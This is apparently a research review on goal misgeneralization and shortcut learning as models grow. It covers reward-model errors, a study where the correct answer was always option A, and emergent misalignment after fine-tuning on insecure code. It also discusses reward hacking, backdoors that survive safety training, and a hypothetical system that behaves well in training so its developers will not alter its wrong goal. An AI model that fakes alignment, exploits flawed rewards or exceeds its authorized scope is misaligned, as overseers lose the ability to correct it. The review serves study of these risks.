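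The team compared models with about 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on the extreme shifts rose with size, but accuracy on the probing shifts did not improve on average. The larger models also tended to fail on the same shifts as the smaller ones. Across all 69 pairs, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the smallest model's and 0.95 with the 13-billion-parameter model's. One would expect these results if larger models have more general skill but no more information about which rule the labels were meant to teach.

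Training methods that work directly on a model's internal representations did somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning on the 15 hardest shifts, but even the best method scored near or below chance on six of them.

### Why larger reward models shared more errors with the untuned model

Clymer and colleagues compared each reward model with the same pretrained model before tuning. The untuned model picked the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the text it predicted better. For LLaMA-30B, the tuned model agreed with the untuned one on 70% of the target examples but judged instruction-following correctly on only 66%.

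As model size increased, the two models were both wrong on a larger share of the examples that at least one of them got wrong. Falling error rates would normally reduce this overlap, so they don't explain the increase. For example, if two models each make independent errors on 40% of examples, both are wrong on 25% of the examples that at least one gets wrong. If each errs on 30%, that share drops to about 18%.

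Example difficulty seems unlikely to be the explanation. Few examples were too hard for both versions in the capability checks, and differences in capability hardly predicted accuracy.

Another possibility is that the reward models learned low perplexity itself as a shortcut. Wrong answers are often harder to predict because there are many ways to get an answer wrong. Picking the less surprising response was right for 78% of the source examples in the extreme shifts and 67% in the probing shifts. If reward models had learned this rule, they should have shared more errors with the untuned model when the rule worked better on their source data, but the correlation was only 0.2.

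Clymer and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that features common in pretraining data are more salient to the model. Internet text contains many helpful or agreeable speakers, for instance, and fine-tuning may teach a reward model to detect such speakers. A larger model might have learned these features more thoroughly, which would account for the growing overlap. The researchers had only weak evidence for this and left the question open. If they are right, what larger reward models retain from pretraining would pull them back towards their old errors, whereas in Pham and colleagues' experiments it may have helped larger image networks recognize birds on unusual backgrounds.

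Later work also suggests that the starting model influences the outcome. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning it on a narrow, harmful task. That activity could predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards.

### When the right answer is always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created a close language-model counterpart of CoinRun. They turned 1,266 mathematical word problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Then they trained ten models from three families by reinforcement learning, with one reward for choosing the correct option and another for using the right format. The reward was correct on every question, but always choosing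 A earned as much as solving the problem. Control models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the control version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, answered about 67% correctly and chose A for about 33%. The version trained on the biased questions answered about 26% correctly, roughly chance level, and chose A for 99%. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A for 94% of questions after the biased training. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and seldom used the shortcut.

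The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could look for cases where the reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong option, usually A. The table shows how often this happened, as judged by a language model. The last column shows results for biased models after 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with the answer always at A | After further shuffled training |
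|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9% | 22% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 31% | 27% | 29% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4% | 9% | 8% |

A stricter check, which looked for the correct number only at the end of the reasoning, gave lower figures but a similar pattern. In the Qwen family, the mismatch was greatest in the middle sizes. The smallest model probably seldom reached the right answer, while the largest two mostly chose the answer they had worked out. In the Llama family, the mismatch grew with size. An experimenter who tested only Qwen models might conclude that size protects against the proxy, and one who tested only Llama models might conclude that larger models pursue it while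 keeping more of their skill. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone does not determine how susceptible a model is.

The experiments did not test why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut. These models may already have earned the reward by solving the problems, so the shortcut would have added little. The first stage of training asked for a letter without any written reasoning, which would have made the shortcut more useful to models that could not do the arithmetic in one step. But Llama 3.1-8B was good at the same problems and still learned to choose A, so ability can't be the whole explanation.

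The habit of choosing A extended beyond mathematics. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for the controls. Further training with shuffled options reduced the habit on mathematics in some models, but in two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, the model still chose A for about 84% of the questions on other subjects.

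Mishra and colleagues also asked that model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. A tester who only listed killing as option A might have concluded that the model had acquired a violent goal, when it had only learned to prefer option A.

### Bad examples and broad misbehaviour

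Researchers have studied much larger models for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow task misbehaves in many situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o and other models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the prompts presented the flawed code as educational.

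*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) classes both emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization as unintended generalization. In emergent misalignment, the training examples teach a harmful behavior, which the model generalizes too broadly, whereas in goal misgeneralization the training signal is correct. Emergent misalignment can therefore indicate how broadly models of different sizes generalize from narrow training, but not how often correct training produces a wrong goal.

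In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the difference between the two copies' scores measured the effect of the insecure code.

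Most of the open models showed no consistent effect. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B were significantly misaligned in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.74 points on average, and GPT-4o lost 2.38. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67, and it came mainly from the models above 200 billion parameters.

The number of training steps may explain part of this trend. In DeepSeek-V3.1, significant misalignment appeared only after the first 8 of 40 steps, by which time the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. A model that learns faster spends more of a fixed training run past this point. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs of open models while keeping at least 90% of the task gain.

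All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and the correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Stopping training early never prevented misalignment without losing more than a tenth of task performance. But reckless medical advice is close in subject to the test questions about harm and safety, so the correlation may partly reflect larger models learning the assigned task better.

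Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to exclude such overlap. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and removed test questions from the same subject area as the training data. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, they calculated

shift = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

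where r is the rate of misaligned answers. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5, half of the largest possible increase. The table gives each model's average, in order of size.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
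| Gemma-4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

There is no clear trend with model size, even within a family. The two Gemma-3 models had almost the same average, and the larger Qwen3 model did slightly better than the smaller one. The two newest models had the lowest shifts, but newer training may not be the reason. The fine-tuning method changed only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, and Ministral-3 also lost general ability, which may have raised its score.

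These results don't contradict the trend that Schreiber and Goldstein found above 200 billion parameters, because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing that large. They are evidence, though, against small models being safe from the effect. Which of two models is more misaligned can also depend on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which, after medical training, about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 9% of Qwen3-8B's. But Qwen3-8B had the higher average across the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues used. Both newer studies trained each model only once or twice on each dataset, so differences between individual models are uncertain.

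### From reward hacking to other behaviour

Reward hacking means exploiting a faulty reward, as the Tetris program did when it paused the game to avoid losing. Domingues and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment. Taylor and colleagues used reward hacking on harmless tasks, while MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic, observed the effect in production reinforcement learning, which developers use to train their own products. The second result suggests that a flaw in ordinary training can lead to broad misbehaviour, even without a dataset of harmful answers.

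There is less evidence on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Taylor and colleagues saw stronger effects in larger models, but weak or no effects in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The reward was again flawed. Such a trend would make reward flaws more harmful in large models, but it would not show that large models learn worse goals from correct rewards.

Studies also disagree on whether larger or more capable models exploit a flawed reward more readily. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews results by model size for several kinds of risk. In one study, more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true one. In another, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized its training objective less than one with 1 billion.

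### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system with a wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors of larger models look like this or are closer to random. They put each question to a model at least 30 times in most experiments and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has bias but no variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

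In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on a test of general knowledge. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

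The team also trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems doing complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable wrong goal.

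This challenges the pessimistic argument, but the measure can mislead because it is a proportion. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.30 is consistent and 0.10 inconsistent, and a larger model has 0.10 of each. The inconsistent share doubles from 25% to 50% because the larger model is less biased, even though it is no more erratic than the smaller one.

The tests also used tasks with a clear correct answer and did not deliberately separate a proxy goal from the intended one. The models that Mishra and colleagues trained to choose A would have looked normal on questions where A was correct. Their errors became consistent only when the researchers moved the correct answer away from A. Low bias on ordinary questions therefore doesn't rule out a wrong goal that affects behavior only in particular situations.

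When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Developers who used averaging to make agents more reliable would therefore reduce random mistakes and leave any consistent ones. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

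They also divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers intended. Only the first could be goal misgeneralization. In 2026 developers reported agents that exceeded their authorized scope, but such incidents alone do not show whether the cause was a wrong goal learned from correct feedback, a faulty training objective or an inconsistent error.

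### Whether size helps or harms

The direction of the trend depends on the behaviour. According to Canale's review, models become better calibrated as they grow, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely, but several studies found that they also become more sycophantic. One preprint Canale cites found something close to the exchange of shortcuts that the pessimistic argument predicts. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. The result is unreviewed and covers only one model family, but none of the comparisons of image classifiers by size showed such a clear exchange.

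Canale also measured how much training it takes to correct a behaviour in models of different sizes, a question that the CoinRun experiments left open. The effort B for a model with N parameters follows the formula

B = a · N^α,

where a and α are constants for each kind of behaviour. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for stated dispositions, such as a willingness to take risky actions. A model ten times larger would then need about 0.9 times as much computation to correct the first and 3 times as much to correct the second. Both grow more slowly than the model itself, which favours the optimist. But the effort rose more steeply among the larger models, so the same formula may not hold beyond 72 billion parameters. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify.

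Canale's last test used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a researcher plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. When training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When general safety training did not include the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. A planted behaviour is not a misgeneralized goal, but developers would have the same difficulty removing a proxy goal if they didn't know which situations reveal it.

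These experiments don't show a general trend that supports either side. Misbehaviour increased most steeply with size in models trained on harmful examples, so that increase doesn't support the pessimist's claim about correct feedback. When the feedback was correct, larger reward models did no better on average on tests designed to expose a wrong rule. Also with correct feedback, larger models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A resisted the shortcut in one family but not in another. The optimist's main claim, that broader training data corrects the goal, remains largely untested because none of these studies varied the breadth of the training data and model size together.

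## How far evidence about perception bears on goals

A classifier that detects grass instead of cows and an agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin fail for similar reasons. Several rules fit the training signal, and the learner's inductive bias selects one that people did not intend. The signal may lack the information needed to choose between the rules, like the missing weather records in the ice-cream example, or it may contain too little of that information to affect an average. Problems with perception and goals can overlap, since the colour channel that a maze agent used to find its target also influenced what it pursued later. The same remedy can work for both. Filming a third object from both viewpoints stopped a robot from choosing its task by viewpoint, much as drawings of some objects seem to help CLIP recognize others.

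Ngo and colleagues expect training to favour the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, other things being equal. In image classification, cues often also differ in how easy they are to extract, and a network may prefer an easier cue that is less reliable. If goals follow the same pattern, an agent could learn a proxy even when the intended goal would earn slightly more reward. The agent that kept collecting useless keys may be an example.

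These parallels make it reasonable to look for clues about goals in research on vision. But pursuing a goal involves more than recognizing it, and some of the differences between perception and goal pursuit affect what happens as models grow.

### Recognizing an object without pursuing it

A classifier only has to name the object. An agent can recognize a coin and still run past it, so better recognition may not change its goal. Classifiers can also detect features without using them, and researchers can study this more easily in classifiers than in agents.

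Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the standard test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could tell the birds apart, even though the background alone was enough to fit its training labels.

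They also found that the network's score for a class was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. As an invented example, suppose a positive total means "waterbird". If a duck contributes +2 and the forest behind it −3, the total is −1, so the network labels the image "landbird", although it would have classified the duck correctly without the background.

This suggests a correction that requires little retraining. A network's last layer weights the features that earlier layers extract and combines them into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM, then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Besides the datasets described earlier, they used CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the shortcut is the mention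 of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average fell because it gives each group the same weight as in the training data, where the shortcut is usually right.

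A pessimist can argue from these results that learning the core feature did not ensure its use, since the network could already recognize the birds and still classified them by background. An optimist can reply that a small correction was enough because the network had already learned most of what the task required.

The correction required examples in which the shortcut failed, and people had to label the groups to find them. Retraining the last layer on the original training images worked less well, perhaps because the network had already fitted the images that were exceptions to the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later method by Qiu and colleagues that needs fewer group labels. It gives more weight to held-out examples on which the network does badly, but the data must still contain such examples.

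The core feature must also be present in the network. In another experiment, the upper half of each image showed a handwritten digit, which was the shortcut, and the lower half showed a car or a truck, which determined the correct label. When the digit always matched the label in training, a new last layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks. It could do so if the digit pointed to the wrong label in just 1% of the training images, because the network had learned the core feature from those rare exceptions.

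Some shortcut reliance seems to originate in layers before the last one. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on stylized images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34%, while training the whole network on such images produced a shape bias of 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

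The equivalent correction for an agent is unclear. The last layer usually chooses one movement at a time, but we infer the agent's goal from where a long series of movements leads. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic also learned different proxies, so correcting one might not correct the other. Still, small corrections have worked in several systems. One CoinRun agent, for example, learned to seek the coin after a person chose between two proposed goals.

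### When competence adds to the harm

A classifier that becomes more capable without relying less on a shortcut still makes fewer mistakes overall, as the larger LAION models did. But an agent uses its skill to pursue whatever goal it has, so Ngo and colleagues warn that better planning can do more harm when the goal is wrong.

The effect can outweigh a real improvement in goals. Suppose an agent in new conditions acts competently with probability c and has a wrong goal with probability w. If the two are independent, it competently pursues a wrong goal with probability c × w. The table compares two invented generations of agents, where c rises from 0.5 in the older to 0.95 in the newer and w falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

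| Outcome | Older agents | Newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competently pursues the intended goal | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Competently pursues a wrong goal | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Does not act competently | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The newer agents have wrong goals less often but competently pursue them more often. To keep the risk of competently pursuing a wrong goal at 0.15, the rate of wrong goals (w) would have had to fall to about 0.16, nearly half its old value.

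The newer agents also do what their designers want more than twice as often. Whether they are better overall depends on how much harm a competent failure does. If incompetent failures do no harm, the newer agents are worse only when one competent failure does more than about ten times as much harm as one success does good. A household robot that tidies the wrong room would do far less harm than that, but an agent that controls a power grid might do more.

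Competence can also raise the frequency of such failures only so far, because c cannot exceed 1. Raising c from 0.95 to 1 would increase the risk by only about 5%, which a small improvement in goals would cancel. Once c is close to 1, the argument has to rest on severity, since a more capable agent can accomplish more in pursuit of a wrong goal.

Competence and goals are unlikely to be fully independent. Varied training can improve both, so the most skilled agents might also have the best goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) points out that in realistic settings a wrong goal often leads to incompetent behaviour. For example, a system that learns to call tumours malignant when a ruler appears in the picture will do badly on more varied pictures. Hadshar therefore thinks developers are unlikely to deploy systems with badly misgeneralized goals. But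 the system's poor performance protects users only if developers test it on pictures where the ruler is misleading.

A small flaw in a goal can matter more as planning improves. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs slightly from people's, a wide search for profitable plans will probably find some that it classifies as honest but people would not. A less capable planner might never find those plans.

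### Situations that are hard to include in training

Researchers can test a classifier by showing it the same cow in twenty settings, and a wrong answer does no harm. Some situations that would distinguish an agent's proxy from its intended goal are much harder to arrange. Some are rare, such as a pandemic. Others would be unsafe to stage, because testing whether an agent would seize control of the computers that monitor it means giving it a chance to do so. Others arise only through the agent's own actions, as when the tree-cutting agent became skilled enough to clear the forest.

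Search also lets an agent create its own distribution shift. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) explains the danger using adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but that a classifier confidently gets wrong. An attacker finds them by calculating which pixel changes would most increase the classifier's error. They rarely occur by chance, so ordinary tests miss them.

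The essay describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along most axes, so it would misclassify some points.

An agent that ranks plans by a learned judgement of what is good resembles the attacker, because it searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the judgement is badly wrong about one plan in a million and gives each of those plans a very high score. An agent that considers ten plans will almost never encounter one, but an agent with the same judgement that considers ten million will encounter about ten and probably choose one of them.

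A capable agent might also behave differently once it can tell that training is over. Ngo and colleagues describe a system with a wrong long-term goal that behaves well in training because high reward makes its developers more likely to deploy it and less likely to alter its goal. Training would then reinforce the wrong goal along with the good behaviour, and more training of the same kind would not reveal the problem. In a small test, they asked GPT-4 whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data, and it classified all of them correctly. A system would need that ability to deceive its developers in this way, but having it is not evidence of a wrong goal. Ordinary image classifiers have no comparable reason to behave differently during tests.

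Developers have several ways to include more of these situations in training:

- They can simulate dangerous or rare events. In the grid worlds, the ACCEL method could create revealing levels that the original training mix did not contain.
- They can continue training after deployment and correct failures as they appear. This works best when mistakes are reversible. The tree-cutting agent could learn from clearing the forest only where trees grew back.
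- They can use written explanations, since a language model can learn about a bank robbery without taking part in one.

Ngo and colleagues cite an encouraging case of generalization from language. OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and the model also followed instructions in French. The pretraining text probably included French. If so, the model was combining things it had already learned in a new way. But written guidance does not always control behaviour. Telling vision-language models to count only what they saw hardly improved their answers about altered animals.

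Developers can also search for failures. In adversarial training, an attacker alters each image within a fixed limit to cause as much error as possible, and the network trains on the altered images. Like minimax regret training for game agents, this improves the worst case, not just the average.

Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, doubted that this method could correct an AI system's judgement of which outcomes are good. Developers would have to specify which changes the attacker may make, although a superintelligent optimizer might be able to change almost anything. They would also need correct labels. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but no similar rule exists for judging unfamiliar outcomes. Asking people about each outcome would be slow and expensive, and their judgement may be unreliable in such cases.

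### Whether larger models share human concepts

Language models may learn concepts that image classification doesn't require, such as honesty, ownership and consent. If those concepts become more like people's as models grow, developers might only have to direct a model towards the right concept, rather than train it on examples of every situation.

Current models have learned many details that nobody programmed into them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites image generators that include nostrils when they draw faces and language models that put English adjectives in the usual order. Ngo and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned human chess concepts such as king safety.

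In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One test compares how a vision model represents pictures with how a language model represents their captions. For each picture, researchers find the k other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly. They then find the k captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and count how many of these belong to the pictures already found. If k is 10 and three match, the overlap is 0.3. This overlap grew with model capability, which Huh and colleagues took as evidence for convergence.

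In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that model size can raise some similarity scores even without real agreement. For several global measures, which compare the arrangement of all the items, the score expected by chance grows with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in the representation and n is the number of items. Wider models can therefore look more alike. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best match expected by chance, and many studies report only the best match. Neighbour overlap is less affected by width because its chance level is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of nearest neighbours compared for each item. With 1,001 items and k = 10, the chance level is 0.01 whatever the width.

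To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how far the score for the true pairing exceeded the shuffled scores. The apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. The models still matched in which items they placed near each other, but not in the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction may have removed a real trend. The correction adjusted the score for the best-matching pair of layers, and chance can affect that score differently in different models. In one family of language models, scores rose with model size before the correction but fell with size after it. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

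They also examined evidence from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that models agree on a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all items with the least total length. In the pairs of models they studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, although the tree seems to be a global structure.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations, which become more numerous as models grow. The shuffling test addresses chance agreement but cannot detect agreement that comes from a shared shortcut. If pictures and captions both associate cows with meadows, a vision model and a language model may both represent cows as close to meadows. Their neighbours will then match even if neither model has separated the animal from its surroundings.

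Models that agree with each other also may not agree with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mentioned the link to human brains only in passing, and treats that link as a separate claim that needs its own test.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a more direct experiment, in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image classifiers adversarially, then altered photographs to change the classifiers' answers. The altered photographs also changed the judgements of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The alterations were at most about a quarter as large as the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs. The classifiers and the people therefore shared some weaknesses. But because the researchers used adversarial training, the result does not show that model size alone would produce this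 overlap.

The result bears on a 2018 disagreement, quoted in the essay, between AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network, to leave odd errors or "squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Christiano expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay's author, who claims no expertise, considers the newer result a sign that Christiano may be right.

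The comments below the essay apply this disagreement to scale. Wei Dai argued that adversarial examples suggest networks have a different inductive bias from people, because they give too much weight to fine detail. Another participant replied that this was not true of large models, and the discussion turned to ViT-22B's shape bias of 87%. A sceptic asked whether scale had caused the improvement, or whether designers had also changed the architecture and training to make models more like people. The CLIP comparisons give the sceptic some support, since larger models did not consistently have a stronger shape bias. The sceptic also worried that if the first very powerful systems learn slightly wrong values, researchers' ability to correct them ten years later may not help.

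The more optimistic participant conceded that neither networks nor human vision generalizes very well to new conditions. On this view, people cope with unfamiliar situations by experimenting, reasoning and sharing what they learn. If that is right, an image classifier is a poor model for an advanced agent, which might also reason about unfamiliar situations. Such an agent could work out what its designers would want, but could also find new ways to pursue a proxy.

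Shared concepts would still help. The last-layer experiments suggest that correcting a network is much easier when it already represents the core feature. But those networks relied on the background until they were corrected, so having the right concept does not determine which concept controls behaviour. Ngo and colleagues add that robust concepts should help goals carry over to new situations, and this applies to wrong goals as well as right ones.

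### Possibility, probability and trend

Evidence from vision supports the claim that a competent system can learn an unintended rule from correct feedback. The game agents show that such a rule can also guide a whole sequence of actions. Together, these findings make goal misgeneralization in larger models a credible possibility. Researchers would need evidence from more realistic conditions to estimate how likely it is.

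Hadshar judged that evidence to be speculative in 2023, after reviewing the literature and interviewing six AI researchers who work on existential risk. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations rather than deployed systems, and Hadshar found no real-world harm. Some examples relied on crude differences between training and testing, such as the moved cheese in the maze. Researchers could observe only the systems' behavior, so they couldn't establish that a system had learned a goal rather than a simple rule of thumb. Hadshar suggests that the evidence may be weak because the problem doesn't affect AI systems much, because it requires more goal-directed systems, or because researchers need better tools to identify it.

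Later experiments resolve some of these doubts, though they are still laboratory tests. The robot policies that reached for the Coke can had learned from a large public dataset in which the researchers had not planted a shortcut. Chen and colleagues altered a robot policy's internal representation instead of only observing its behaviour, but the effect was partial.

The probability of goal misgeneralization depends on how often training fails to distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, how often the learner then adopts the proxy, and how often the two diverge in use. Vision benchmarks can measure comparable rates for a known cue in a chosen set of images. Researchers can't simply transfer those rates to future agents, because they have no representative sample of the situations those agents will face. The vision results should lead someone who thought goal misgeneralization almost impossible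 to take it more seriously, but they don't justify a particular probability.

Inferring a trend is even harder. In the calculation above, the risk depends on both competence and the frequency of wrong goals, and shortcut reliance in vision is mainly evidence about the second. The vision results are also mixed, with larger models relying less on some cues and about as much on others. Even where reliance falls, the improvement may not carry over to robots. In one comparison, a backbone's general performance did not predict the viewpoint shortcut in policies built on it, but the comparison did not measure whether the backbones themselves relied on viewpoint. A better test would measure reliance on the same cue in backbones of several sizes and in the policies built on them, while keeping the robot data fixed.
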